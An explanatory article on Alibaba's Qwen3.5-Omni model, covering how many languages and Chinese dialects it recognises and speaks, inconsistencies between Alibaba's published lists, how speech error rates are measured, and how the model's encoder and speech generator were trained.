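# Qwen3.5-Omni: languages covered in speech recognition and speech generation, and limits on long audio and video

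## What Qwen3.5-Omni is and how speech systems are measured

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text or speech. Alibaba released it on 30 March 2026, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) followed in April. Developers call such a model "omnimodal" because a single system handles all these kinds of input together. Older voice assistants passed the user's words from a speech recogniser to a language model and then to a speech synthesiser. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a part called the Thinker takes in every kind of input and writes text, and another called the Talker turns that text into speech.

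Alibaba says Qwen3.5-Omni recognises speech in 113 language varieties and generates it in 36, counting each language or dialect on its lists as one variety. These counts don't measure how well the model handles each variety. The model accepts up to 256K tokens of input, which Alibaba equates with more than 10 hours of audio or over 400 seconds of 720p video (frames 720 pixels high) at one frame per second.

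### Variants and access

Two press reports at the release, The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* and Abdullahi's (2026) *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba’s Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet*, list three variants: Plus, Flash and Light. The Qwen team's technical report covers only Plus, the larger model, and Flash, the smaller and faster one. It has no scores for Light, so it gives no basis for assuming that Light performs like the other two. Alibaba Cloud's *Omni-modal overview*, a guide for customers choosing a model, recommends Plus and Flash for spoken output and omits Light. Averaged over the team's 60-language recognition test, Flash's error rate is more than one and a half times that of Plus. However, Flash starts replying to spoken input sooner, with a theoretical delay before the first sound of 235 milliseconds, compared with 435 for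 Plus, when serving one user at a time.

People can use the model on Alibaba's chat website, and developers can use it through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to Alibaba's servers and receive answers. The Japanese edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* documentation, dated 31 March 2026, already contains working code for using Plus through the API. Alibaba did not publish the weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run the model on their own machines. The Decoder noted that this broke with earlier Qwen releases. Some developer blogs wrongly sent readers to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to download the weights.

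Outside testers can check the claims by sending recordings to the service and scoring the output, but they cannot inspect the model itself and must work within Alibaba's request limits. The current English edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* documentation lists a limit of 3 hours of audio or 1 hour of video per input, which is much less audio and much more video than the headline figures.

Qwen3.5-Omni is no longer Alibaba's newest model of this kind. Alibaba Cloud now recommends Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which answers only in text, for analysing recordings. It still recommends Qwen3.5-Omni for customers who upload a file and want a spoken reply.

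### Recognition, generation and tokens

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into written text in the same language. Speech generation produces spoken audio, either as the model's own answer or by reading out text the user supplies (text-to-speech). A model may support a language for only one of these tasks. Alibaba lists Ukrainian for recognition but not for generation, so a Ukrainian speaker can expect the model to understand a spoken question but to answer in writing or in another language. Speech translation is a separate task with its own scores.

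Models process material in units called tokens. In text, a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The model divides sound by time, and each audio token that reaches the Thinker represents about 160 milliseconds of the recording. Images and video frames also become tokens, and the number depends on their size. Speech uses many tokens. In a sample request in Alibaba Cloud's documentation, a developer asks Plus who it is, and the short reply takes 20 text tokens and 83 audio tokens.

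A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Qwen3.5-Omni's is 256K (262,144) tokens. The recording, the instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the model's answer must all fit inside it. Even if a ten-hour recording fits, the model may miss something said in the fourth hour.

### Counting errors

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. A tester needs a recording and a correct transcript of it, the reference. A program lines up the system's output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where the system wrote a different word; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added a word that nobody spoke. With N for the number of words in the reference,

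WER = (S + D + I) / N

and lower is better. Suppose the speaker reads "the ferry leaves the island at seven on Monday morning", which is ten words, and the system writes "the ferry leaves the island at eleven Monday morning". It has substituted "eleven" for "seven" and deleted "on". That gives (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20%. The two mistakes count equally, although a passenger would hardly notice the missing "on" and would miss the boat because of the other. WER measures fidelity to the wording, and it is only a rough guide to whether a transcript is usable.

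A WER can exceed 100% because N counts only the words in the reference, while the number of insertions has no limit. If the system gets all ten words of the ferry sentence right but then falls into a loop, as recognisers sometimes do, and adds twelve extra words, its WER is 12 / 10, or 120%.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* includes WERs above 100% in a comparison of generated speech. To calculate WER for generated speech, testers can run the audio through a recogniser and compare its transcript with the text that was supposed to be read aloud. A product of the speech company ElevenLabs scored 114.8% in Thai and 102.0% in Hebrew. These scores mean that the counted errors outnumber the words in the text, but readers cannot tell from the score alone how many words came through correctly. The recogniser's own mistakes also count against the voice under test, and recognisers make more mistakes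 in some languages than in others.

Spelling conventions also affect the score. If the reference has "seven" and the system writes "7", a direct comparison would count this as an error, so testers first convert both texts to one format. For a test of sung Chinese, for example, the Qwen team converted the transcripts to simplified characters before scoring. Two laboratories with different conversion rules can get different error rates from identical output.

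WER also requires dividing text into words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not have spaces between words, so two programs may split the same sentence differently. For such languages, testers use the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters. CER is usually lower than WER because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong but only one character. If a system's only error in the ferry sentence is writing "mourning" for "morning", its WER is 1 in 10, or 10%, and its CER, not counting spaces, is 1 in 45, or about 2.2%.

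The 60-language recognition table in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a character error rate for some languages and a word error rate for the others, and the Qwen team calls the average of the column WER. This average is a defensible way to compare systems, since each language has the same measure for every system. But it is not the share of words that a typical user would find wrong, and comparing it with an average from another publication makes sense only if both cover the same languages and score the same ones by character.

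### What people read in FLEURS and Common Voice

Most of the multilingual figures for Qwen3.5-Omni are based on FLEURS, a public test set in 102 languages that Alexis Conneau, Min Ma and colleagues published in 2022. The sentences come from English-language Wikimedia sites and include news items, travel guides and educational texts for children. Translators had put them into the other languages for an earlier test of machine translation, and native speakers then read the translations aloud, with up to three readers for each sentence. Every language has the same content, so a harder topic can't explain a high error rate in one of them. But the speakers are reading translated encyclopaedic prose, which may be quite different from how people talk in that language. The test portion is also small, around 350 different sentences per language, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point between two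 systems may be a difference of only one or two dozen words.

The Qwen team uses FLEURS to test speech recognition in 60 languages, to test speech translation, and to build an internal test of generated speech in nine languages. Because all three tests draw on the same material, good results on them are not fully independent. FLEURS has also been public for years, so the very large amounts of text and audio used to train the model may include some of it.

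Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of speech recordings from volunteers, who read sentences from a website into whatever microphone they have. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches its text. The project had released recordings in 29 languages when Rosana Ardila and colleagues described it in 2020, and version 15, from 2023, has more than 100 languages. Its speakers and recording conditions are more varied than those of FLEURS, but the amount of speech differs enormously between languages. The Qwen3.5-Omni team reports Common Voice results only for English, Mandarin, Cantonese and the Mandarin of Taiwan.

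In both collections people read from a text, and read speech is easier to recognise than conversation. Readers speak alone, in complete sentences, and usually close to the microphone. People in conversation hesitate, abandon sentences halfway, swallow syllables, interrupt each other and mention names that no language model would predict. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* roughly shows the difference for Mandarin. Plus has an error rate of 2.9% on FLEURS and 5.84% on the meeting recordings in WenetSpeech, a Chinese test collection. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main rival in the Qwen team's tables, the rate rises from 3.6% to 14.21%. Conversation doesn't account for the whole increase, since speakers in a meeting also tend to sit further from the microphone. But the two systems are less than a point apart on read sentences and more than eight points apart on meetings, so a FLEURS score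 is a poor predictor of how a system will handle a phone call or a meeting.

### Listed and measured support

When a vendor lists a language, it is saying that the model accepts speech in that language and will attempt a transcript. Companies don't have to meet any agreed level of accuracy before listing a language. Testers measure accuracy by playing the system recordings with known transcripts and counting the errors.

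Alibaba's list of languages for speech recognition includes both Italian and Malayalam, a language of southern India, but doesn't show how much accuracy differs between them. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives Plus an error rate on FLEURS of 0.8% for Italian and 18.8% for Malayalam. Some of that gap probably comes from the measure, because Malayalam packs into one long word what Italian spreads over several, so a single mistake affects more of the sentence. Other listed languages have no published error rate. Maori is one of them, although FLEURS contains Maori recordings. This isn't evidence that the model handles Maori badly, but a prospective user can only rely on Alibaba's claim or test the model.

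The Qwen team chose the test sets, the 60 languages and the rival systems for its own tables, and a company has obvious reasons to prefer comparisons that it wins. However, the FLEURS recordings are free to download, so anyone who pays for the API requests can repeat the recognition test or run it in another language, such as Maori.

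## What the published language counts include

The language table in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects that the model accepts as speech, which add up to Alibaba's figure of 113 for speech recognition. The 74 that appears in some press coverage leaves out the dialects. The Decoder reported both parts of the total but put only the 74 in its subheading. For speech output, the table lists 29 languages and 7 Chinese dialects, 36 in all.

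The same table gives 201 languages for text, so people can write to the model in many languages not listed for speech.

The table's caption refers only to Plus. Alibaba Cloud's current Chinese documentation gives counts of 113 for input and 36 for output for the whole Qwen3.5-Omni series, so customers have reason to expect the same coverage from Flash. Qwen's product page for the realtime version of Flash, which handles live conversation, lists "60+" languages for input and "30+" for output. The input figure is correct but lower than the full count of 74. The output figure is correct only if some dialects count as languages, because the output list has just 29 languages.

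Alibaba has not extended the recognition list since. The newer Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash accepts the same 113 varieties.

### The languages by region

The table below groups Alibaba's entries by each language's region of origin. The grouping is rough because many or most speakers of English, Spanish, Arabic and several other languages live elsewhere.

| Region | Speech recognition | Speech generation |
|---|---|---|
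| Northern, western and southern Europe | 19: Asturian, Basque, Catalan, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, Galician, German, Greek, Icelandic, Italian, Maltese, Norwegian Bokmål, Norwegian Nynorsk, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish | 12: Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Icelandic, Italian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish |
| Central and eastern Europe | 17: Belarusian, Bosnian, Bulgarian, Croatian, Czech, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Macedonian, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Serbian, Slovak, Slovenian, Ukrainian | 3: Czech, Polish, Russian |
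| Middle East, Caucasus and Central Asia | 10: Arabic, Azerbaijani, Georgian, Hebrew, Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Persian, Tajik, Turkish, Uyghur | 4: Arabic, Hebrew, Persian, Turkish |
| South Asia | 10: Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu | 2: Hindi, Urdu |
| East Asia | 5: Cantonese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Mongolian | 3: Chinese, Japanese, Korean |
| Southeast Asia | 7: Cebuano, Filipino, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese | 5: Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese |
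| Africa south of the Sahara | 3: Afrikaans, Lingala, Swahili | none |
| Pacific | 1: Maori | none |
| Constructed languages | 2: Esperanto, Interlingua | none |
| Chinese dialects | 39, named further down | 7: Beijing dialect, Cantonese, Nanjing dialect, Shaanxi dialect, Sichuanese, Southern Min, Tianjin dialect |
| Total | 113 | 36 |

Thirty-six of the 74 languages are European. They include Asturian, which has at most a few hundred thousand speakers in northern Spain. Hausa, Amharic, Burmese and Uzbek, each with tens of millions of speakers, are not on the list.

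Of the 74 languages the model recognises, 43 are not on its speech output list. For this count, Filipino and Tagalog are treated as a match (Filipino is the standardised national form of Tagalog), both forms of Norwegian are matched to the single Norwegian output entry, and the Cantonese dialect entry counts as Cantonese. Central and eastern Europe has the most missing languages, with 17 recognised and three spoken. In South Asia, the model recognises ten and speaks two. Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi and every recognised language from sub-Saharan Africa are missing from the output list.

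The Beijing dialect is the only entry Alibaba lists for speech generation but not for recognition. This omission may not matter much, because standard Mandarin pronunciation is based largely on Beijing's, so the entry "Chinese" probably covers most of what a Beijing speaker says.

### Where Alibaba's own lists disagree

The customer documentation almost matches the technical report. Alibaba Cloud's Chinese documentation and the English documentation on Qwen's developer platform both state 74 languages and 39 dialects for recognition. They list the same 39 dialects as the report, in the same order, but only 73 languages. The language list includes Gujarati, which the report's table lacks, and omits Cantonese and Lingala, which the table has.

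The omission of Gujarati is almost certainly a mistake in the technical report. The Qwen team tested recognition in Gujarati and published an error rate of 13.9% for Plus, so the model does accept it. The discrepancy over Cantonese has no practical effect, because the documentation lists it as a dialect. The only evidence that the model supports Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, is its mention in the technical report, which gives no test score for it, so it would be sensible to test Lingala before relying on it.

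The documentation names 73 languages, and adding either Lingala or Cantonese would bring the total to 74. Alibaba may have meant to include Lingala and count Cantonese only as a dialect, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

An earlier edition, Alibaba Cloud's Japanese documentation, splits the total differently. Dated 31 March 2026, the day after the release, it divides the 113 into 92 languages and 21 dialects, but then lists 73 languages and 39 dialects by name. The same table gives the predecessor model 10 languages and 9 dialects but lists 10 and 8. The stated totals for both models match the later editions, but the breakdowns into languages and dialects do not.

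### Entries that overlap

The technical report's table lists Cantonese three times, as a language, as "Guangdong Cantonese" and as "Hong Kong Cantonese". The Guangdong and Hong Kong varieties differ in accent and some vocabulary, but their speakers understand each other easily, and the language entry already covers both.

The Chinese documentation lists *Guangdonghua*, literally "Guangdong speech", a common everyday Chinese name for Cantonese. The technical report translates it as "Guangdong Mandarin", meaning Mandarin as people from Guangdong speak it. This meaning is more likely, since the dialect list already has two other entries for Cantonese.

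The entry for Taiwan is harder to interpret because Qwen's documents disagree. The technical report lists "Taiwanese Mandarin", while the English and Japanese documentation lists "Taiwanese Hokkien". The Chinese name, "Taiwan speech", could mean either. A listener from Beijing can follow Taiwanese Mandarin without much effort but would understand almost nothing of Hokkien, which belongs to Southern Min. Southern Min also has its own entry at the end of the list, so if "Hokkien" is the right translation, Alibaba has counted it twice, once by itself and once as part of Southern Min. The Qwen team did publish a recognition score for the Mandarin of Taiwan, which supports the technical report's wording. The Southern Min entry is therefore the better guide for Hokkien speakers.

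Norwegian counts as two languages on the recognition list because it has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Norwegians speak their local dialects and learn to write in one standard or the other. The distinction makes some sense for speech recognition, since the model has to choose a spelling for its transcript, but less for speech generation, where Alibaba lists Norwegian once.

Esperanto and Interlingua are constructed languages, designed as a common second language for people of different countries. Esperanto has an active community of speakers, including a few who grew up with it, while Interlingua has a much smaller following. The model recognises both, but this adds little to the number of people who can talk to it in their first language.

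Other entries are separate languages by political or literary convention. Many linguists regard Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as standard forms of one language. Tajik is a form of Persian that speakers in Tajikistan write in Cyrillic. Hindi and Urdu share most of their everyday grammar and vocabulary and differ mainly in script and formal words. Arabic is a single entry, although a Moroccan and an Iraqi speaking their home dialects may struggle to understand each other. Forms of Chinese make up 41 of the 113 entries, more than a third, counting "Chinese", Cantonese and the 39 dialects. If Alibaba had divided Arabic by country as it divided Chinese by province, the total would be well above 113.

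### The 39 Chinese dialects

Sixteen of the dialect entries refer to a province or a larger region: Northeastern Mandarin, Anhui, Fujian, Gansu, Guangxi, Guizhou, Hainan, Henan, Hubei, Hunan, Jiangxi, Shaanxi, Shandong, Shanxi, Sichuan and Yunnan. Seventeen refer to cities: Changsha, Chongqing, Hangzhou, Hefei, Jinan, Kunming, Lanzhou, Nanchang, Nanjing, Shanghai, Shenyang, Taiyuan, Tianjin, Wenzhou, Wuhan, Yinchuan and Zhengzhou. The remaining six are two kinds of Cantonese, Guangdong Mandarin, Taiwan Mandarin, Hakka and Southern Min.

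Many of the cities lie inside provinces that are also on the list: Changsha in Hunan, Lanzhou in Gansu, Hefei in Anhui, Zhengzhou in Henan, Wuhan in Hubei, Kunming in Yunnan, Taiyuan in Shanxi, Nanchang in Jiangxi and Jinan in Shandong. Shenyang is in the northeast, which is also listed. A speaker from any of these ten cities falls under two entries. Zhejiang province has no entry, but two of its cities, Hangzhou and Wenzhou, do.

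Alibaba's term "dialect" translates the Chinese *fangyan*, "regional speech", which covers everything from a local accent to speech that outsiders cannot understand. Linguists writing in English usually prefer the neutral word "varieties", or "Sinitic languages" for the larger groups. They commonly distinguish seven to ten such groups. Every list includes Mandarin, by far the largest, along with Wu, Yue (which includes Cantonese), Min, Hakka, Xiang and Gan. Some classifications also separate Jin, spoken in and around Shanxi, from Mandarin, and treat two smaller groups, Hui and Pinghua, as distinct.

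More than half of Alibaba's dialect entries are forms of Mandarin. A speaker from Beijing can usually understand the speech of Jinan or Shenyang and, with some practice, that of Chengdu or Kunming. The entries for Shanghai, Hangzhou and Wenzhou instead belong to Wu, and the Wenzhou variety is notoriously hard to understand, even for people from other Wu-speaking towns. Changsha speech belongs to Xiang, Nanchang speech to Gan and Taiyuan speech to Jin. The list counts all of these alike as dialects. The model can apparently draw some of the distinctions, since its description of a recording of rappers from several parts of China, a sample in Qwen's documentation, identifies one singer's Hangzhou dialect as Wu.

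A province is also a poor unit for describing speech. Fujian has several mutually unintelligible Min varieties, including those of Fuzhou and Xiamen, and Hunan has both Xiang and Mandarin. "Fujian dialect" could therefore mean one Min variety, several of them, or Mandarin with a Fujian accent. The last is plausible because the technical report also lists "Guangdong Mandarin", so at least some provincial entries are regional forms of Mandarin. A city entry such as "Changsha dialect" is more informative than "Hunan dialect", from which someone in a village in western Hunan learns little.

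There is no neutral way to count how many languages the varieties of Chinese make up. Mutual understanding doesn't give a clear number, because speech in China, as in much of Europe, changes gradually from one town to the next. People in neighbouring towns understand each other, but people at opposite ends of the region do not. Understanding also depends on experience. Most people in Shanghai follow Mandarin because they learned it at school, but few people in Beijing follow Shanghainese. Tests based on writing or national identity count Chinese as one language but Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as three. ISO 639-3, the international standard for language codes, gives the major Chinese groups their own codes and also places them all under a "macrolanguage" called Chinese.

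The total falls from 113 to 100 if Cantonese is counted once instead of three times (two fewer entries), Norwegian is counted once instead of twice (one fewer), and the ten cities are folded into the surrounding provinces or regions (ten fewer). A stricter method would drop the dialect list and add only the six major Chinese groups that the 74 languages don't already include (Wu, Min, Hakka, Xiang, Gan and Jin), for a total of 80. Neither figure is more correct than Alibaba's. But a company that counts by province and one that counts by language group could report 113 and 80 for identical coverage, so totals from different vendors can't be compared without reading the lists.

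### How many languages the predecessor covered

The Decoder and Abdullahi write that Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, recognised 11 languages and 8 Chinese dialects, for a total of 19 varieties. Qwen's English documentation lists the same numbers for Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the version that Alibaba sold as a service. It also lists an older model, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, which handled only Chinese and English.

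| | Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Qwen3-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: languages | 2 | 11 | 74 |
| Recognition: Chinese dialects | none listed | 8 | 39 |
| Generation: languages | 2 | 11 (10 in older editions) | 29 |
| Generation: Chinese dialects | none listed | 8 | 7 |
| Preset voices | 4 | 17 to 49, depending on version | 55 |

The 11 languages are Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Thai is uncertain because versions of Alibaba Cloud's documentation, *Omni-modal (Qwen-Omni)*, differ. The documentation as it stood on 24 December 2025 lists ten languages for speech output, not including Thai, and the Japanese edition of March 2026 also omits it. The current Chinese and English editions include Thai for both input and output.

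Based on these lists, "11 to 74" is a fair comparison because both figures count only languages. "19 to 113" is also fair because both figures include dialects, though part of the increase comes from how finely the new dialect list divides China. The count grows by a factor of between six and seven for languages alone, and just under six when dialects are included. Comparing 11 with 113 would be wrong because only the newer model's figure includes dialects.

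Qwen's documents for Qwen3-Omni list 19 input languages and 10 output languages. The 10 match the ten languages in the December 2025 documentation, which groups Chinese dialects under "Chinese" and does not count them separately. If Qwen counted input the same way, the 19 input languages don't include dialects either, and it is a coincidence that 11 languages and 8 dialects also add up to 19. The service documentation also has exactly the same entries for input and output, although the model's own documents describe a system that understands more languages than it speaks. Someone may have copied the output list into the input column.

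In that case, The Decoder's starting figure is too low, and the number of recognised languages grew nearly fourfold, from 19 to 74. More cautiously, the number rose to 74 from somewhere between 11 and 19.

The number of languages for speech generation grew less, from 10 or 11 to 29. The number of Chinese dialects listed for output fell from eight to seven because Shanghainese was dropped, though it remains on Qwen3.5-Omni's recognition list. A business that used the older service to speak Shanghainese to customers has no published assurance that the newer model can do the same.

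### The ten languages in the abstract

The technical report gives three different language counts for speech generation. The count is 36 in the introduction, including dialects, and 29 in the section on speech tests, excluding them. The abstract describes "multilingual understanding and speech generation across 10 languages with human-like emotional nuance".

The first two counts are consistent, but the third, the abstract's figure of ten, needs explaining. It may mean that the model speaks 29 languages but conveys convincing emotion in only ten, though the report doesn't identify those ten or describe a test that would have picked them out. More likely, the figure is left over from the previous generation, which officially had ten output languages. Either way, the table that names all 36 varieties is better evidence than a round number in an abstract, and the customer documentation matches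 it.

### Preset voices

Reports also differ on the number of voices. The Decoder gives 55, and Abdullahi gives 50. Alibaba's documentation lists 55 in its Chinese, English and Japanese editions, and the Japanese edition dates from the day after the release. Abdullahi's figure may be rounded.

A voice is a preset speaker, such as "Tina" in Alibaba Cloud's sample code, and the number of voices doesn't depend directly on the number of languages. According to The Decoder, some of the 55 voices are multilingual, while others are for particular dialects or situations. The total has grown less than the jump in languages might suggest. The December 2025 version of Qwen3-Omni-Flash had up to 49 voices, and earlier versions had 17.

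Customers can also add to the 55 voices by uploading a recording of a speaker for Plus or Flash to imitate. Alibaba Cloud offers this voice cloning for the standard versions of the two models but not for the dated snapshots, the frozen copies developers use when they want the model's behaviour to stay the same. Cloning does not add a language to the list.

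## How the model recognises and produces speech in many languages

Qwen3.5-Omni uses the same encoder and Thinker for every language it recognises, including Italian, Malayalam and Hakka, and the same Talker for every language it speaks. To add languages, the Qwen team mostly had to add training data.

### From a recording to text

Suppose someone asks in Italian when the next train to Bologna leaves, and the question lasts four seconds. The system first converts the recording to 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, which gives 64,000 numbers. From these it computes a mel spectrogram, a chart of how strong the low and high frequencies are at each moment. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond slice of the recording and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low frequencies than at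 high ones. The finished chart has about 400 columns of 128 numbers each.

The model's audio encoder, the Audio Transformer (AuT), passes this chart through four convolution blocks, which combine neighbouring values and reduce the number of columns 16-fold. This leaves about 25 audio tokens, each covering 160 milliseconds, or roughly one syllable. Attention layers then refine each token using the tokens around it. During training, the Qwen team varied how much surrounding audio these layers could use, so that the encoder works on both complete recordings and live speech, where the rest of the sentence hasn't arrived yet. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 8 seconds for the predecessor's encoder.

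An audio token is a list of numbers describing a moment of sound. The Thinker takes in the 25 audio tokens along with any instructions and the earlier conversation, and writes text one token at a time. Depending on what the user wants, it either transcribes the Italian question about the train or answers it without transcribing it first. A recognition score is therefore only indirect evidence of how well the model answers spoken questions.

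The Thinker started with the parameters of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's text model, which had learned from text in 201 languages. This helps with recognition, because a model that has learned which Italian words often occur together can choose between two that sound alike. But this training can also lead it to write a likely word that nobody said.

### From text to a voice

The Talker receives the Thinker's text as it is generated, along with the conversation so far and the model's internal representation of the user's audio and images. This lets the Talker adapt its loudness and tone to the conversation. It also has its own prompt, which describes the voice or includes a sample of it.

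The Talker produces speech as a series of codes. Each code is the number of an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of sound patterns learned from recordings. One entry can't capture a voice precisely, so the model uses several codebooks. The first gives a rough match to the sound, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Engineers call this residual vector quantisation. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer of this type from the same team, with 16 codebooks of 2,048 entries each. The first mainly captures what the speaker says, and the other 15 add acoustic detail. The Qwen team has not published these numbers for Qwen3.5-Omni's tokenizer.

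For each short frame of speech, the Talker predicts the first code and a small add-on network fills in the rest. A convolutional network then turns the codes into an audio waveform. This network uses only codes that have already arrived, so playback can begin before the Talker finishes the sentence.

The Talker in Plus takes 14.9 milliseconds to produce a frame of speech, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives the ratio of processing time to playing time as 0.187. These figures imply that each frame lasts about 80 milliseconds (14.9 / 0.187), or 12.5 frames per second. Frames of output speech are therefore half as long as frames of input speech.

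### Training data for the encoder

The Qwen team trained AuT from scratch on 40 million hours of audio. During training, a decoder attached to the encoder predicted the transcript of each recording, and both parts were adjusted to reduce the errors, but only the encoder is used in Qwen3.5-Omni.

There was too much audio to transcribe by hand, so the transcripts were machine-made, which researchers call pseudo-labels. They came from Qwen3-ASR, a family of speech recognisers that the Qwen team presented in its *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). The smaller of its two published versions can process 2,000 seconds of speech per second on one processor. At that speed, a hundred processors would finish 40 million hours in just over a week.

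Qwen3-ASR, which produced transcripts used to train the new encoder, is based on Qwen3-Omni, the predecessor of Qwen3.5-Omni. The encoder may therefore have inherited some of the older model's tendencies.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives the ratio of Chinese, English and other languages in the encoder's data as 3.5:3.5:3. If the ratio refers to hours, that is 14 million hours each of Chinese and English and 12 million hours of other languages. For the predecessor, the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives a total of 20 million hours, 10% of it speech recognition data in other languages. The data in other languages would then have grown from 2 million hours to 12 million. The 2 million figure is uncertain, because the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* describes the same stage of the predecessor's training and puts the total at about 40 million hours. With that total, the 10% would be about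 4 million hours, and the growth would be about threefold.

### Transcripts for 30 of the 74 languages

The additional data for the new encoder covers "more than 20 languages", while Alibaba's list for speech recognition has 74. The coverage of Qwen3-ASR probably explains the lower number. It supports 30 languages:

- **East and Southeast Asia:** Cantonese, Chinese, Filipino, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese
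- **South Asia and the Middle East:** Arabic, Hindi, Persian and Turkish
- **Europe:** Czech, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Macedonian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Swedish

Qwen3-ASR, which wrote the transcripts, supports 30 languages, or 28 without Chinese and English, which fits "more than 20". Qwen3.5-Omni covers all 30, but the other 44 of its 74 languages are not on Qwen3-ASR's published list. They include Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu, Ukrainian, Hebrew and Swahili. Qwen3-ASR covers Chinese dialects better. It supports 22, mostly listed by province, and many of the city dialects on Qwen3.5-Omni's list belong to those provinces. Hakka is on Qwen3.5-Omni's list but has no counterpart on Qwen3-ASR's.

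Even among the 30 languages, the transcripts must vary widely in quality. On FLEURS, the larger published version of Qwen3-ASR has an error rate of 2.4% in Chinese and Italian, but 28.1% in Greek, 29.9% in Persian and 34.2% in Hungarian. A Hungarian transcript with about one error for every three words is poor training data. Qwen3-ASR's average error rate over all 30 languages is 12.6%, compared with 8.2% for Whisper-large-v3, an older recogniser from OpenAI.

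Yet Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has error rates of 4.9% in Hungarian and 4.7% in Greek on FLEURS. The Qwen team may have used a stronger version of Qwen3-ASR, but even the commercial version has an error rate of 21.8% in Hungarian. The team may also have discarded the worst transcripts. Random mistakes do limited harm in any case, because if the recogniser misspells a word differently each time, the correct spelling is still the most consistent pattern. Systematic mistakes, such as misspelling a name the same way every time, are more likely to pass from one model to the next.

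For the other 44 languages, Qwen3-ASR would be an unreliable source. It labels the language before writing the transcript, and a recogniser that doesn't support Slovak might well label it as Czech and spell it accordingly. An unpublished version with more languages is possible but not very likely, because Alibaba's later recognisers didn't expand the range. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (September 2026) and the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (October 2026) both still give a total of 30 languages. The September report describes training data for Vietnamese and Thai as comparatively limited, and data for Maori or Kyrgyz must be much scarcer.

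The model did learn some of the 44 languages well, with FLEURS error rates of 3.2% in Ukrainian and 3.3% in Slovak. It must have learned these two at least partly from something other than reliable Qwen3-ASR transcripts, most likely the later training of the whole model. After aligning the encoders with the language model, the Qwen team trained all parts together on about 4 trillion tokens, of which 1.99 trillion were audio. At 160 milliseconds per token, that would be up to 88 million hours of sound, more than twice the amount used for the encoder alone. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't break these hours down by language or explain where their transcripts came from.

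Some of the rest may have come from public collections. Asturian and Maori are in FLEURS, and Esperanto, Interlingua and Norwegian Nynorsk are in Common Voice, which would explain some of the more surprising entries on Alibaba's list. This is a guess, but if it is right, the model learned some languages mainly from read speech and from little conversation.

### Vocabulary and language switching

The Thinker's text vocabulary grew from about 150,000 tokens to 250,000. Developers build such a vocabulary by starting with single bytes, the basic units of computer text, and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text. Frequent English words become single tokens, but words from languages with less text in the sample remain in pieces. In the worst case, a single Hindi letter takes three tokens. The smaller vocabulary could already represent every language, but it needed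 more tokens for the same text, and the Thinker takes one step for every token it writes. A larger vocabulary leaves room for more merges in the less represented languages. The Qwen team reports that encoding and decoding became 10 to 60% more efficient in most languages.

The Qwen team noticed that the model gave worse answers to spoken questions than to the same questions in writing. In later training, the team had the model answer the written version of a question, then trained it to give that answer to the spoken version. This can make its answers to spoken Italian questions as good as its answers to written ones, but it can't correct weak answers to the written questions.

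In longer conversations, the model sometimes changed language without being asked. Someone who speaks Italian throughout might get a reply partly in English, which the Talker would read out as written. To reduce this, the Qwen team used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Responses also scored higher for keeping a consistent persona and following instructions over many turns. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* has no figures on how often the model switched languages before or after this training.

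For speech output, the team trained the Talker on more than 20 million hours of multilingual speech. That is about four times as much speech, for roughly three times as many languages, as the separate text-to-speech model in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, which used over 5 million hours for 10 languages. It is unknown how the Talker's hours divide among its 29 output languages. The team then continued training on a higher-quality selection, because noisy recordings had caused the Talker to produce sounds that didn't match its text. It also used human judgements of speech in several languages to train the Talker to favour the versions people preferred.

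### Why text and speech fall out of step

A frame of generated speech lasts 80 milliseconds in every language, but the amount of speech per text token varies widely. The word "the" takes about a tenth of a second to say, while the few tokens in "1,847" take two seconds or more. A second of speech also corresponds to more text tokens in languages where the vocabulary splits most words into several pieces.

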